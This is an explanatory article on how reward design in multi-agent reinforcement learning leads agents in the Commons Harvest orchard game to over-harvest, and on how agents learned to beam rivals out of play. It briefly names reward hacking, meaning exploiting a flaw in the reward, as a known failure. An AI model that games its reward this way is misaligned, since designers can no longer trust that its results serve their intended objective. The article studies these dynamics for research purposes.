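# How Changes to the Training Reward Produce Selfish Harvesting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

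## The shared orchard, the agents and their rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. When the agents draw on a stock that can run out, such as fish in a bay or groundwater, the scoring rule strongly affects whether the stock lasts.

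Much of the research on this question uses one simple computer game, in which agents walk around an orchard and eat apples that regrow only near other apples. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built the first version for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), adapting a laboratory game that Marco Janssen and colleagues had made for human players. The game now goes by several names (Commons Harvest, Harvest, the commons game), and even versions with the same name can differ.

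### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning runs in small time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in the orchard is usually a small coloured picture of the squares around it, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a single number. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, nowadays almost always a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting for less:

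return of agent i = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … = Σₜ γᵗ·rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Both the game and the agent's choices involve chance, so the goal is to maximise the average return over many plays. Perolat and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so an apple 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts less than 0.01 times as much.

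A Markov game extends the scheme to several agents. They all act at once, the next state depends on the current state, their combined actions and chance, and each agent then gets its own reward. One agent can gain without another losing. Each agent in the orchard sees only part of the world. In the 2017 game, it saw 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it had eight actions: stepping in four directions, rotating in either direction, standing still, and firing a beam at other agents.

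The simplest way to train such a group is independent learning, in which each agent updates its policy using its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The underlying theory assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but for any one agent they change whenever another agent updates its policy. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that independent learners treat their co-players as static, which can keep them from finding good joint behaviour. So when a group of independent learners empties an orchard, the reward and the learning method are both possible causes.

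### A stock that everyone can empty

Economists call the orchard a common-pool resource. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, 2017) defines this as one where it is hard to control who uses the resource, and where each use leaves less for others. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the usual examples. A renewable common-pool resource has a stock (the fish in the sea) and a flow (the new fish each year). The flow depends on the stock, so taking too much today reduces what anyone can take tomorrow.

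Such resources tend to produce social dilemmas, situations in which each agent can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Willis and colleagues make this exact for Markov games. They sort policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set, and call the game a social dilemma if the returns meet these conditions:

1. The group's total return is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects.
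2. For every agent there is at least one combination of the others' policies against which it earns more by defecting.
3. Every agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier definition of a social dilemma, in which agents must be tempted to defect by "fear", "greed" or both. Fear means that an agent does better by defecting than by cooperating when others defect. Greed means that it does better by exploiting cooperators than by cooperating with them.

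Neither definition settles which orchard policies count as cooperative. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a single choice, but in the orchard it is a pattern across hundreds of small moves, and a policy can show more or less of it. Hughes and colleagues altered the game so that some agents could not gather apples where apples were sparse, and counted those agents as the cooperators. They then plotted what a cooperator and a defector each earn as the number of other cooperators rises (a Schelling diagram), and the curves satisfied their definition. This is good evidence that the orchard is a social dilemma, though it depends on defining cooperation as not gathering apples where they are sparse.

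The orchard is harder than a one-shot dilemma because an agent gets its reward as soon as it eats an apple, while the resulting loss comes later, when fewer apples grow. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if, over a short enough horizon, the policy with the highest return is always a defecting one. Willis and colleagues add that the harvester gets the whole benefit while all agents share the later loss. To learn restraint, an agent must therefore connect eating an apple now with the loss of apples much later, many of which would have gone to other agents.

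In a related game called Clean Up, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Hughes and colleagues class it as a public-goods dilemma, where cooperating means making a sacrifice to provide something for everyone. The orchard game is a commons dilemma, where agents cooperate by passing up a benefit. The difference matters for training because an agent can fail at Clean Up by never learning to clean, whereas cooperating in the orchard game only requires it to stop harvesting.

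### The rules of Commons Harvest

An agent earns +1 for each apple it eats and, in the basic game, nothing for anything else. An eaten apple may regrow in the same place. Its chance of regrowing at each step depends on how many uneaten apples are within a radius of two squares, and is zero if there are none. The table gives these chances for the 2017 game and for Melting Pot, a later suite of multi-agent test games from DeepMind, along with the average wait for regrowth if the number of apples within that radius stays the same.

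| Apples nearby | 2017 game: chance per step | Average wait | Melting Pot: chance per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

An episode, one complete play of the game, lasted 1,000 steps in the 2017 version. Under the Melting Pot rule, an empty spot with a single apple beside it would take that long, on average, to regrow an apple. Thinning a patch therefore does nearly as much harm as clearing it. A cleared patch with no other apples in range stays empty until the game resets. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) observes that an agent on its own has no reason to take a patch's last apple, except near the end of the episode, but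 an agent playing with others does, because another agent may take it first.

Agents can also fire a beam at one another. In the 2017 game, the beam removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target can't eat during those steps and the shooter spends time aiming. The beam also affects the resource, because fewer agents are harvesting while the target is gone.

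| Version | Agents | Layout | Effect of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons game (2017) | 12 | Large open map, with walled maps for some experiments | Removes the target for 25 steps |
| Harvest (2018) | 5 | Apple density varies across the map | Fines the target |
| HarvestPatch (2020) | 5 at a time, from a population of 30 | Separate patches, regrowth radius of 3 | −50 for the target, −1 for the shooter |
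| Commons Harvest: Open, first Melting Pot (2021) | 16 | Open map with patches | Removes the target for a time |
| Commons Harvest: Open, Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) | 7 | Four large patches and two small ones | Removes the target for a time |
| OpenHarvest (2026) | 5 language models | Six patches, hidden rules | Costs the target 12 steps and no points |

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) introduced HarvestPatch in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They spaced the patches so that apples in one cannot help another regrow. The last apple in each patch, which they call "endangered", is therefore a clear test case for selfish harvesting. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest version, OpenHarvest, in *OpenSocialJax*. Its apples vary in colour and ripeness, and the players have to work out which give the most reward and which regrow fastest.

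Smaller changes can matter too. In the game that *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes, apples cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) shrinks the orchard to an 8 × 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples and two agents that can see everything. Those two agents face a much easier problem than twelve agents that each see only part of a large map. A result from one version of the game can at most suggest what will happen in another.

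In HarvestPatch, each hit carries a penalty of 50, which cancels the value of 50 apples, so the group's total reward can collapse while the orchard is perfectly healthy. McKee and colleagues saw negative returns early in training for this reason. Their agents fired often at first and improved quickly once they learned not to. Hughes and colleagues, whose beam also imposes fines, avoid this confusion by reporting apples eaten separately from total reward.

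### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to one another, so a group that shares its orchard well in training may stop doing so when a newcomer arrives. Melting Pot tests for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The substrate includes the map, the apples and the rules. The agents under test form the focal population. They may practise on the substrate without limit, but they never train with the background population, a set of agents that the test's designers trained beforehand and held back. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The focal agents do not learn during the test.

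If focal agents outnumber the newcomers, the scenario is in "resident" mode, and it shows whether an established group can withstand a few outsiders. The reverse is "visitor" mode, which typically shows whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. The score is the average return of the m focal agents:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) · (sum of the focal agents' returns)

For the open orchard, Agapiou and colleagues provide two scenarios, both in resident mode with five focal agents and two background agents. The background agents over-harvest in both. In one scenario they also fire the beam readily, because they trained alongside agents that earned extra reward for firing. In the other they never fire, because firing reduced their reward in training. For both scenarios, the designers recommend that the focal agents harvest with restraint and use the beam to keep the background agents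 away from the patches, since restraint alone would leave the apples to the background agents.

Researchers usually rescale the score so that 0 is an agent acting at random and 1 is an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return. Agents in the orchard can score above 1. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report an average of 1.63 for their best agent across the two scenarios. Leibo and colleagues had already explained that this can happen because exploiters maximise only their own reward and so do poorly in games that require cooperation.

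The focal score also omits the background agents' rewards and how rewards are divided among the focal agents. Suppose five focal agents earn 20, 20, 10, 10 and 0, and the two background agents earn 40 each. The score is 60/5 = 12. It would still be 12 if each focal agent had earned 12, or if the background agents had eaten none of their 80 apples. A high score in Melting Pot is therefore evidence that a policy performs well with unfamiliar agents, but it is weaker evidence about the total harvest and no evidence about fairness.

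### Four measures of a group's harvest

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of outcomes for the whole group, which later work has largely kept. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ agent i's total undiscounted reward over the episode. Each measure is an average over episodes.

**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

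The original text also describes efficiency as an average over agents, but the formula divides by time, not by the number of agents. This changes only the scale when the group size is fixed, but it affects comparisons between groups of different sizes.

**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If three agents eat 60, 30 and 10 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps, efficiency is 100/1,000 = 0.1 apples per step. The gaps between pairs are 30, 50 and 20, and the double sum in the equality formula counts each gap twice, which gives 200. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 100 = 600, so equality is 1 − 200/600, or about 0.67. If one agent had eaten all 100 apples, efficiency would still be 0.1 but equality would fall to 0.33. If each had eaten 20, equality would be 1 but efficiency would fall to 0.06.

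The lowest possible equality among N agents is 1/N, so a value of 0.33 means that one agent gets all the reward in a group of three, but that rewards are much less concentrated in a group of twelve. The formula is also unreliable when fines push returns below zero, so Leibo and colleagues count negative returns as zero.

**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect reward:

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward

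If a group eats at an even pace through 1,000 steps, S is about 500. If it strips the orchard at an even pace by step 200, S is about 100. S does not take the state of the trees into account. It also weights every agent equally, so an agent that eats one apple at step 900 raises S as much as one that eats fifty around the same time. For OpenHarvest, Guo and colleagues use a more direct measure, the step at which the last apple disappears.

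**Peace** counts the agents that are in play and not sitting out a hit:

P = (N·T − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

If 12 agents play for 1,000 steps and 40 hits each remove an agent for 25 steps, the group loses 1,000 agent-steps. Then P = (12,000 − 1,000)/1,000 = 11, meaning that 11 of the 12 agents are active on average. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) divides by N·T instead, which gives a share of about 0.92 for the same episode. Peace is the easiest of the four measures to misread, because its value can be low while the orchard flourishes, since agents that keep knocking each other out of the game leave more apples on the trees.

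### The objective, the reward and the policy

When an orchard ends up bare, it is easy to confuse the designer's objective, the training reward and the policy. The designer's objective is what the people who set up the training want, usually a high and lasting total harvest. The training reward is the number each agent receives at each step. The policy is what the agent ends up doing.

Caftory and colleagues describe why the objective and the reward tend to differ. People state social goals for a whole group and judge them over a whole episode, whereas an agent sees a small part of the map and learns from feedback at each step, so somebody has to translate the goals into rewards. In the basic orchard game, the objective and the reward differ even though efficiency is just the sum of the agents' own rewards divided by time, with every apple counted once. Each agent maximises only its own part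 of that sum, and it discounts future rewards, which the efficiency measure does not.

The same reward can also produce different policies, depending on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues trained agents on +1 per apple with two standard algorithms. With DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action and reuses stored experience, they reproduced the 2017 pattern, in which groups first ruin the orchard and later recover. *Gossip Agents* points out that these groups recover because agents remove one another with the beam, not because they hold back. With PPO, which learns only from fresh play, the groups kept over-harvesting however long the training ran. Caftory and colleagues suspect that PPO gets stuck because, once greedy play dominates, the agents no longer generate examples of anything else, but they did not test this directly.

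A mismatch can therefore arise between the objective and the reward, or between the reward and the policy. The known failures of trained agents, such as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions), differ partly in where they arise. Whether an outcome is a failure also depends on whose objective is considered. Perolat and colleagues set out to describe what self-interested learners do, so a bare orchard was a finding for them, though it would have been a failure for someone who wanted apples.

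McKee and colleagues use "selfish" both for behavior that is the opposite of prosocial and for populations whose reward takes no account of others. An agent with a purely individual reward may still learn to leave the last apple alone, so it is safer to use the word more narrowly, for a policy that raises the agent's own return but lowers the others' combined return by more. Suppose an agent strips a patch and ends the episode with 10 more apples than if it had left the patch alone, while the others end with 30 fewer. Its policy is selfish, whatever its motives and whether or not its network represents the other agents. If stripping the patch instead leaves the agent itself with 5 fewer apples, its policy is poor rather than selfish, even if the others lose just as many.

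## Why a reward for one's own harvest leads to over-harvesting

In the orchard game, the basic reward gives an agent +1 for each apple it harvests. Groups that learn from it usually strip the orchard, even though the reward includes no penalty for sharing and no bonus for beating the others.

Agents trained on the plain reward for their own harvest often leave the ground bare. If a designer adds a bonus to that reward and the agents still leave bare ground, the bonus may have caused it or may have made no difference. Every experiment with an altered reward therefore needs a second group trained on the plain reward, with the same map, number of agents and learning algorithm.

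### The price of one extra apple

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing has an effect of about −1 on the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of it.

The same sum works for apples. Let n agents share an orchard, and suppose that eating one extra apple now costs the group C future apples, with the loss falling equally on everyone:

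- the taker nets 1 − C/n
- each of the others nets −C/n
- the group nets 1 − C

If C is below 1, the group gains when an agent takes the extra apple. If C is above n, the taker loses as well, so even an agent that cares only about its own harvest should leave it. If C is between 1 and n, taking the apple benefits the taker but hurts the group.

The table shows this calculation for C = 3. The last column covers the case where the lost apples would have appeared 100 steps later. With the 2017 game's default discount factor (γ = 0.99), each of those apples counts as 0.37 of an immediate one.

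| Agents (n) | Taker's net gain | Group's net gain | Taker's net gain with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | +0.63 |
| 7 | +0.57 | −2 | +0.84 |
| 12 | +0.75 | −2 | +0.91 |

With two agents, an agent that takes an extra apple loses 0.5 overall, so it has a reason to hold back. With seven, it gains 0.57 while the group loses 2. If all seven take an extra apple, each gains 1 but bears a seventh of the 21 lost apples, so each ends 2 down. An agent that leaves its apple while the other six take theirs does even worse, ending 2.57 down. Discounting can lead even two agents to over-harvest. They would hold back if they gave future apples their full weight, but when they discount them, each gains 0.45 by taking one more.

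C depends on the state of the trees. Under the 2017 rules, an empty spot has a 0.05 chance of regrowing an apple at each step if three apples are in range, and a 0.01 chance if two are. Suppose an agent eats one of three apples around an empty spot, and that apple takes 75 steps to grow back. If agents immediately pick every apple that appears on the spot, it yields 0.75 apples on average in that time instead of 3.75, so C is 3. Eating one of four apples would not have reduced that spot's yield, since its chance of regrowing is the same with three neighbours as with four. If an agent eats the last apple in an isolated patch, C is the number of apples the patch would have produced before the end of the episode.

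The formula also assumes that an apple the agent leaves will still be there later. If the other agents strip every patch they reach, the apple will be gone, so taking it now is worth nearly a full point to the agent, however large C is.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict the simple formula. In *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of several Melting Pot games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed cooperators trained on the group's reward with defectors each trained on its own reward. In the open orchard, an agent did better by cooperating as long as all the others cooperated, and better by defecting once some of the others defected. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, this is fear without greed. The formula predicts both fear and greed, because 1 − C/n stays the same whatever the others do. But the defectors typically ate the last apple in a patch, and in a well-kept orchard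 that can easily push C above n, so that the defector harms itself too.

Greed may still be present in other versions of the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes a test in which two agents each earned about 0.3 per step when both held back and about 0.06 when both stripped the apples and stunned each other. Some of that gap must come from time lost to stunning rather than from a lack of apples. The paper concludes that the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear, depending on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow.

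The arithmetic isn't peculiar to orchards either. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, built a model of a commercial fishery in which each agent keeps its own catch while everyone bears the fall in the stock. For agents that look only one step ahead, fishing at full effort is the equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by easing off alone. They also derived how large the natural stock must be to survive full effort from everybody:

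minimum stock = eʳ·N·E / (2(eʳ − 1))

Here r is the growth rate, N the number of agents and E the maximum effort of each. With r and E both set to 1, this comes to about 0.79 units of stock per agent. Below that level the agents have to learn restraint, which was harder for larger groups. Groups of 32 and 64 avoided depleting the stock only where depletion was practically impossible, unless the agents could see a shared repeating signal that they could use to take turns.

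### From the arithmetic to a habit

A learning agent adjusts its policy in response to the rewards it happens to receive, without calculating C/n. These adjustments favour eating even more strongly than that calculation would.

The agents in the 2017 commons game used DQN, which keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return that follows from taking action a after observation o. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

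target = r + γ · (highest Q value among the actions available at the next observation)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. At first the agents move at random. When an agent eventually steps onto an apple, r is 1 and its estimate for that action rises. Estimates then rise for moves that bring the agent next to an apple, because from there it can take an action with a high estimate. The value spreads backwards one step at a time, and the agent learns to head for apples and then for dense clusters of them.

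An agent that leaves an apple gets a reward of 0 at that step. The benefit is another apple, perhaps dozens of steps later, and the updates have to carry its value back through every step in between, shrinking it each time. The agent also benefits only if it eats the new apple itself. If the new apple grows 100 steps from now, discounting reduces its value to about 0.37. If seven agents are equally likely to eat it, it adds about 0.37/7, or 0.05, to the expected return of the agent that held back, compared with 1 for eating the apple in front of it now.

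The loss is also hard to detect, because the game never gives a reward of −3 at any step. An agent that has eaten too much finds fewer apples later, but that number also depends on chance and on what the other agents did in the meantime. The agent may not have the patch in view when the apples fail to grow. Researchers call the task of linking a result to the earlier action that caused it temporal credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues describe it as error-prone for both animals and algorithms, and name it as one of two obstacles to cooperation in games like this.

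Their own agents used A3C, an algorithm that changes the policy directly. It makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow are better than the agent expected. It calculates those rewards by adding up what the agent receives over a limited number of steps, plus a learned estimate of everything after that. The reward for eating an apple comes within those steps, but much of the lost regrowth comes later and can affect the update only through the estimate. The agent learns this estimate from play with its current partners. If they strip every patch, an apple left on the tree is worth almost nothing to the agent that left it, and an accurate estimate will be correspondingly low.

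The second obstacle is that several agents have to hold back together. When one agent leaves an apple during random exploration, a neighbour usually eats it. The neighbour's reward then strengthens its tendency to harvest, while the agent that held back gets no reward for doing so. In the mixed groups of the *SocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues found that a single defector severely cut the other players' returns. The cooperators had learned to leave more apples in each patch, so they abstained more often as the defector thinned the patches, leaving it the remaining apples. One defector did much less harm on a map with two walled rooms, because after emptying one room it had to find its way into the other.

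### Twelve learners in the commons game

Perolat and colleagues began with a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. A lone agent bears all the harm from taking an extra apple. The agent's returns rose steadily during training, and it learned a near-optimal policy, harvesting efficiently without exhausting the trees. So the learning algorithm can learn restraint when the agent that holds back receives the benefit.

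This control is imperfect because the comparison changes the map as well as the number of agents. The group experiments used a much larger map, which one agent cannot empty but several easily can. Willis and colleagues later varied the number of agents in one orchard and also saw larger groups collapse.

The main experiment put twelve agents on the large open map, each learning from a reward for its own apples. For about the first 900 episodes, a phase that Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the orchard stayed healthy. The agents wandered around and ate the apples they came across, too inefficiently to outpace regrowth, and the total harvest was close to its peak for the whole experiment. Their sustainability score was already falling, though, as they gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also learned not to fire the beam, since firing it brought no benefit that they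 could detect.

The harvest collapsed from around episode 900 because the agents had become so quick that the apples had no time to regrow. At the low point of this "tragedy" phase, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when moving at random. In a typical episode from this phase, the orchard was bare by about step 500, roughly halfway through.

The agents' returns fell because each agent had become better at finding and eating apples. In a single-player game, a falling return normally suggests that training has gone wrong. Individual rewards alone could not have distinguished failed training from improved harvesting, so Perolat and colleagues introduced their four group measures.

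The harvest began to recover around episode 1500, and the researchers call the period after that maturity. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, and the trees lasted through the whole episode. The agents would seem to have learned to share if we looked only at those two measures.

### Fewer harvesters, not gentler ones

The peace measure fell throughout the recovery. Once apples were scarce, the agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam left its apple free for the shooter. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when apples were plentiful. The trees recovered because this left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so keeping six of the twelve agents out for a whole episode would take 240 hits.

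Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents then often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower. Only the beam had changed, so this is good evidence that the recovery depended on removing competitors.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to hold a territory, such as a corner of the map, and drive the others out. It roamed over a smaller area than they did and ate more. The trees inside the territory stayed healthy, while the other eleven agents depleted the rest of the map, which was most of its area. All twelve had the same reward and the same learning algorithm. But the agent with the beam bore nearly all of the loss from each extra apple it ate in its territory, as if n were 1, and it harvested sustainably there. A reward for one's own harvest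 therefore empties an orchard only if the agents share access to the trees.

Perolat and colleagues note that people have found similar solutions. Fishers in some lobster fisheries hold territories, and human players in laboratory versions of the game have divided the resource among themselves.

But exclusion made the results less equal. On further maps, Perolat and colleagues let every agent fire and varied the walls around four regions. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the rewards became. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

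The agents also fired the beam more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared policies from late in training that used the beam with policies that did not. An agent earned more by firing, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium everyone fired. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. The beam reduced the harvesting pressure on the apples but created a second social dilemma over its own use.

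### The pattern in later experiments

In research from 2025 and 2026, groups of agents each rewarded for their own harvest still learn to deplete the orchard, but the recovery is much less dependable.

It was already missing from some earlier work. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained five selfish A3C agents, which did well early on but then emptied the orchard sooner and sooner as they became more efficient. On average, they ate an apple a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas harvesting at an even pace would put the average halfway through. In their version, the beam fines its target instead of removing it, so agents could not use it to reduce the number of harvesters. This fits the exclusion explanation, although the learning algorithm was also different.

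In the *SocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO. Agents rewarded for their own apples reached an average return of 67 in the open orchard, against 420 for agents that shared a common reward. The measure of apples left on the map was 0.91 for the first group and 23.68 for the second. The orchard could thus support a far larger harvest than the selfish agents got from it. The variation between the selfish agents' runs rounds to zero, as one would expect if every group ate the starting stock and little else.

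The 2026 evidence on recovery is mixed. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the recovery with DQN, but not with PPO under any of the settings they tried. In *Gossip Agents*, ten DQN learners with the plain reward peaked at about 67 apples each and then declined to roughly 50. Their sustainability score fell from about 480 to 260 during training. These agents had a beam that removes its target, and they were less peaceful than any of the groups that also earned reward for a good reputation. Agents in those groups ended above 110 apples each, so the environment did not cause the poor harvest.

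Even a group that uses the beam freely may fail to recover. The agents in *Gossip Agents* saw only five squares in each direction, whereas the 2017 agents saw twenty squares ahead, and a shorter view may make it harder to guard a territory. Nobody has tested whether the shorter view explains the difference in results.

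## Changing how much an agent's reward counts the others

The most direct way to change how selfishly agents harvest is to change whose apples count in each agent's reward, while keeping the orchard, its rules and the learning algorithm the same. A designer can add to an agent's reward when other agents collect apples, which encourages restraint, or subtract from it, which discourages restraint.

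### The self-interest weight

Willis and colleagues use a scheme that they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of the reward it earns and gives away the rest in equal parts to the other n − 1 agents. It then learns from this training reward:

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · (sum of the other agents' Rⱼ)

Here Rᵢ is what agent i earns in the game itself, and s is the self-interest weight. At s = 1, each agent has a purely individual reward. At s = 1/n, an agent's own apples count as much as anyone else's, so all agents receive the same team reward, which is the group's total divided by n.

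Suppose one of seven agents eats 12 apples and the other six eat 5 each. With s = 1, the first agent's training reward is 12. With s = 0.5, it keeps 6 and receives a twelfth of each other agent's 5, for a total of 8.5. With s = 1/7, every agent gets 6. The rewards add up to 42 in all three cases because the exchange only redistributes reward among the agents.

The earlier sum for one extra apple, which costs the group C future apples, carries over easily. Reward exchange mixes the taker's own 1 − C/n with the others' −C/n, so the taker's training reward changes by

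s·(1 − C/n) + (1 − s)·(−C/n) = s − C/n

Over-harvesting therefore benefits an agent when s is greater than C/n, which is about 0.43 with seven agents and C = 3. The loss is C/n whatever the value of s, because every agent loses the same amount and the weights in an agent's mixture of rewards sum to one. Sharing discourages over-harvesting by reducing the gain, since the agent keeps only a fraction s of the reward for the apple it eats.

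With a team reward, the condition becomes C < 1, which is also the condition for the extra apple to benefit the group. But a team reward doesn't change how much the agent discounts future apples. If C is 3 and the lost apples would have grown 200 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces their value to about 0.4 of an apple. Because that is less than the one apple gained now, an agent with a team reward would take the extra apple too.

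### Rewarding agents for being ahead

A designer can also go past s = 1 and make the other agents' harvest count against an agent. The result is a relative reward:

relative reward of agent i = Rᵢ − λ · (average of the other agents' Rⱼ)

Setting λ = 0 gives the individual reward again, and with λ = 1 an agent earns only its lead over the average of the others. Apart from scale, λ = 0.5 is the same as s = 2 in the exchange formula. An agent that takes an extra apple now gains from the damage to the others, and its training reward changes by 1 − (1 − λ)C/n. The agent benefits from over-harvesting whenever this change is positive.

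Suppose an apple is so valuable to the orchard that C = 10, as the last one in a patch might be. With seven agents and λ = 0, eating it changes the taker's reward by 1 − 10/7 = −0.43. With λ = 0.5, the change is +0.29. The change becomes positive above λ = 0.3, so the new reward removes the reason for restraint even though the apples are the same.

The table gives the change in the taker's training reward for seven agents. The values of C are illustrations and not measurements.

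| Future apples lost (C) | Relative reward, λ = 0.5 | Individual reward, s = 1 | Half shared, s = 0.5 | Team reward, s = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.86 | +0.71 | +0.21 | −0.14 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.57 | +0.07 | −0.29 |
| 5 | +0.64 | +0.29 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| 10 | +0.29 | −0.43 | −0.93 | −1.29 |

At λ = 1, the taker gains a full point whatever C is. The relative rewards of all n agents add up to (1 − λ) times the total harvest, so at λ = 1 their sum is zero whether the orchard is flourishing or bare. If depletion reduces every agent's harvest equally, no agent's training reward changes.

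### Pong with a movable reward

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early controlled experiment of this kind, changing one number in the reward and keeping everything else the same. They trained an independent DQN agent for each paddle in Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. An agent that missed the ball always lost a point. Its opponent received ρ, which the researchers set at nine values between +1 and −1.

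The parameter ρ corresponds closely to the weights above if an agent's own result is −1 when it misses and 0 when its opponent misses. With ρ = +1, each agent earns its own result minus its opponent's (λ = 1). With ρ = 0, each agent has an individual reward. With ρ = −1, both agents lose a point at every miss, which is a team reward apart from scale.

The researchers trained each pair for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps, then recorded ten games. The table shows seven of the nine settings.

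| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Equivalent weight | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | λ = 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | λ = 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| +0.25 | λ = 0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | s = 1 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | s = 0.67 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | s = 0.57 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | s = 0.5 (team reward) | 655 | 393 |

As the agents' interests became more aligned, rallies shortened until the middle of the scale, lengthened slowly to about six hits, and then jumped to several hundred once the other agent's miss counted three-quarters as much as an agent's own. Near full alignment, some pairs of paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across, where a random move could do little harm. The averages in this range are very uncertain (655 ± 543) because some rallies went on almost indefinitely and others ended normally.

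Changing the reward also affected how soon agents served. The agent that has just scored must press a button to put the ball back in play. If neither agent ever chooses to serve, an occasional random action restarts the game after a little over 400 frames. Agents that earned something for scoring served sooner, and sooner still when they earned more. At ρ = 0 and below, no agent could gain anything from play, and the agents learned not to serve. At ρ = −1, the agents played long rallies but avoided starting them.

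Pong has no stock to deplete, so the experiment is more relevant to the method than to harvesting. It shows that changing one weight can turn competitors into partners without changing the game or the learning algorithm. Intermediate values are also worth testing, since the two ends of the scale alone would have missed the dip and the jump. The variation across the ten games does not show how much a second training run would have differed.

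### How much sharing an orchard needs

Game theorists had already asked how much players must care about one another before they cooperate. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a multiple α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome that is best for the group becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone. In the apple sum, this level is (1 − C/n)/(C − 1), or 0.29 for seven agents and C = 3, which is equivalent to the same threshold of s = 0.43 in the exchange formula.

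For their version of the tragedy of the commons, however, Apt and Schäfer find that the level is infinite, meaning that no finite α makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The difference arises because players can vary their harvest smoothly. At the optimum, a player who harvests slightly more reduces the group's total by almost nothing but gains in proportion to the extra amount, so any remaining self-interest is enough to tempt someone to take more.

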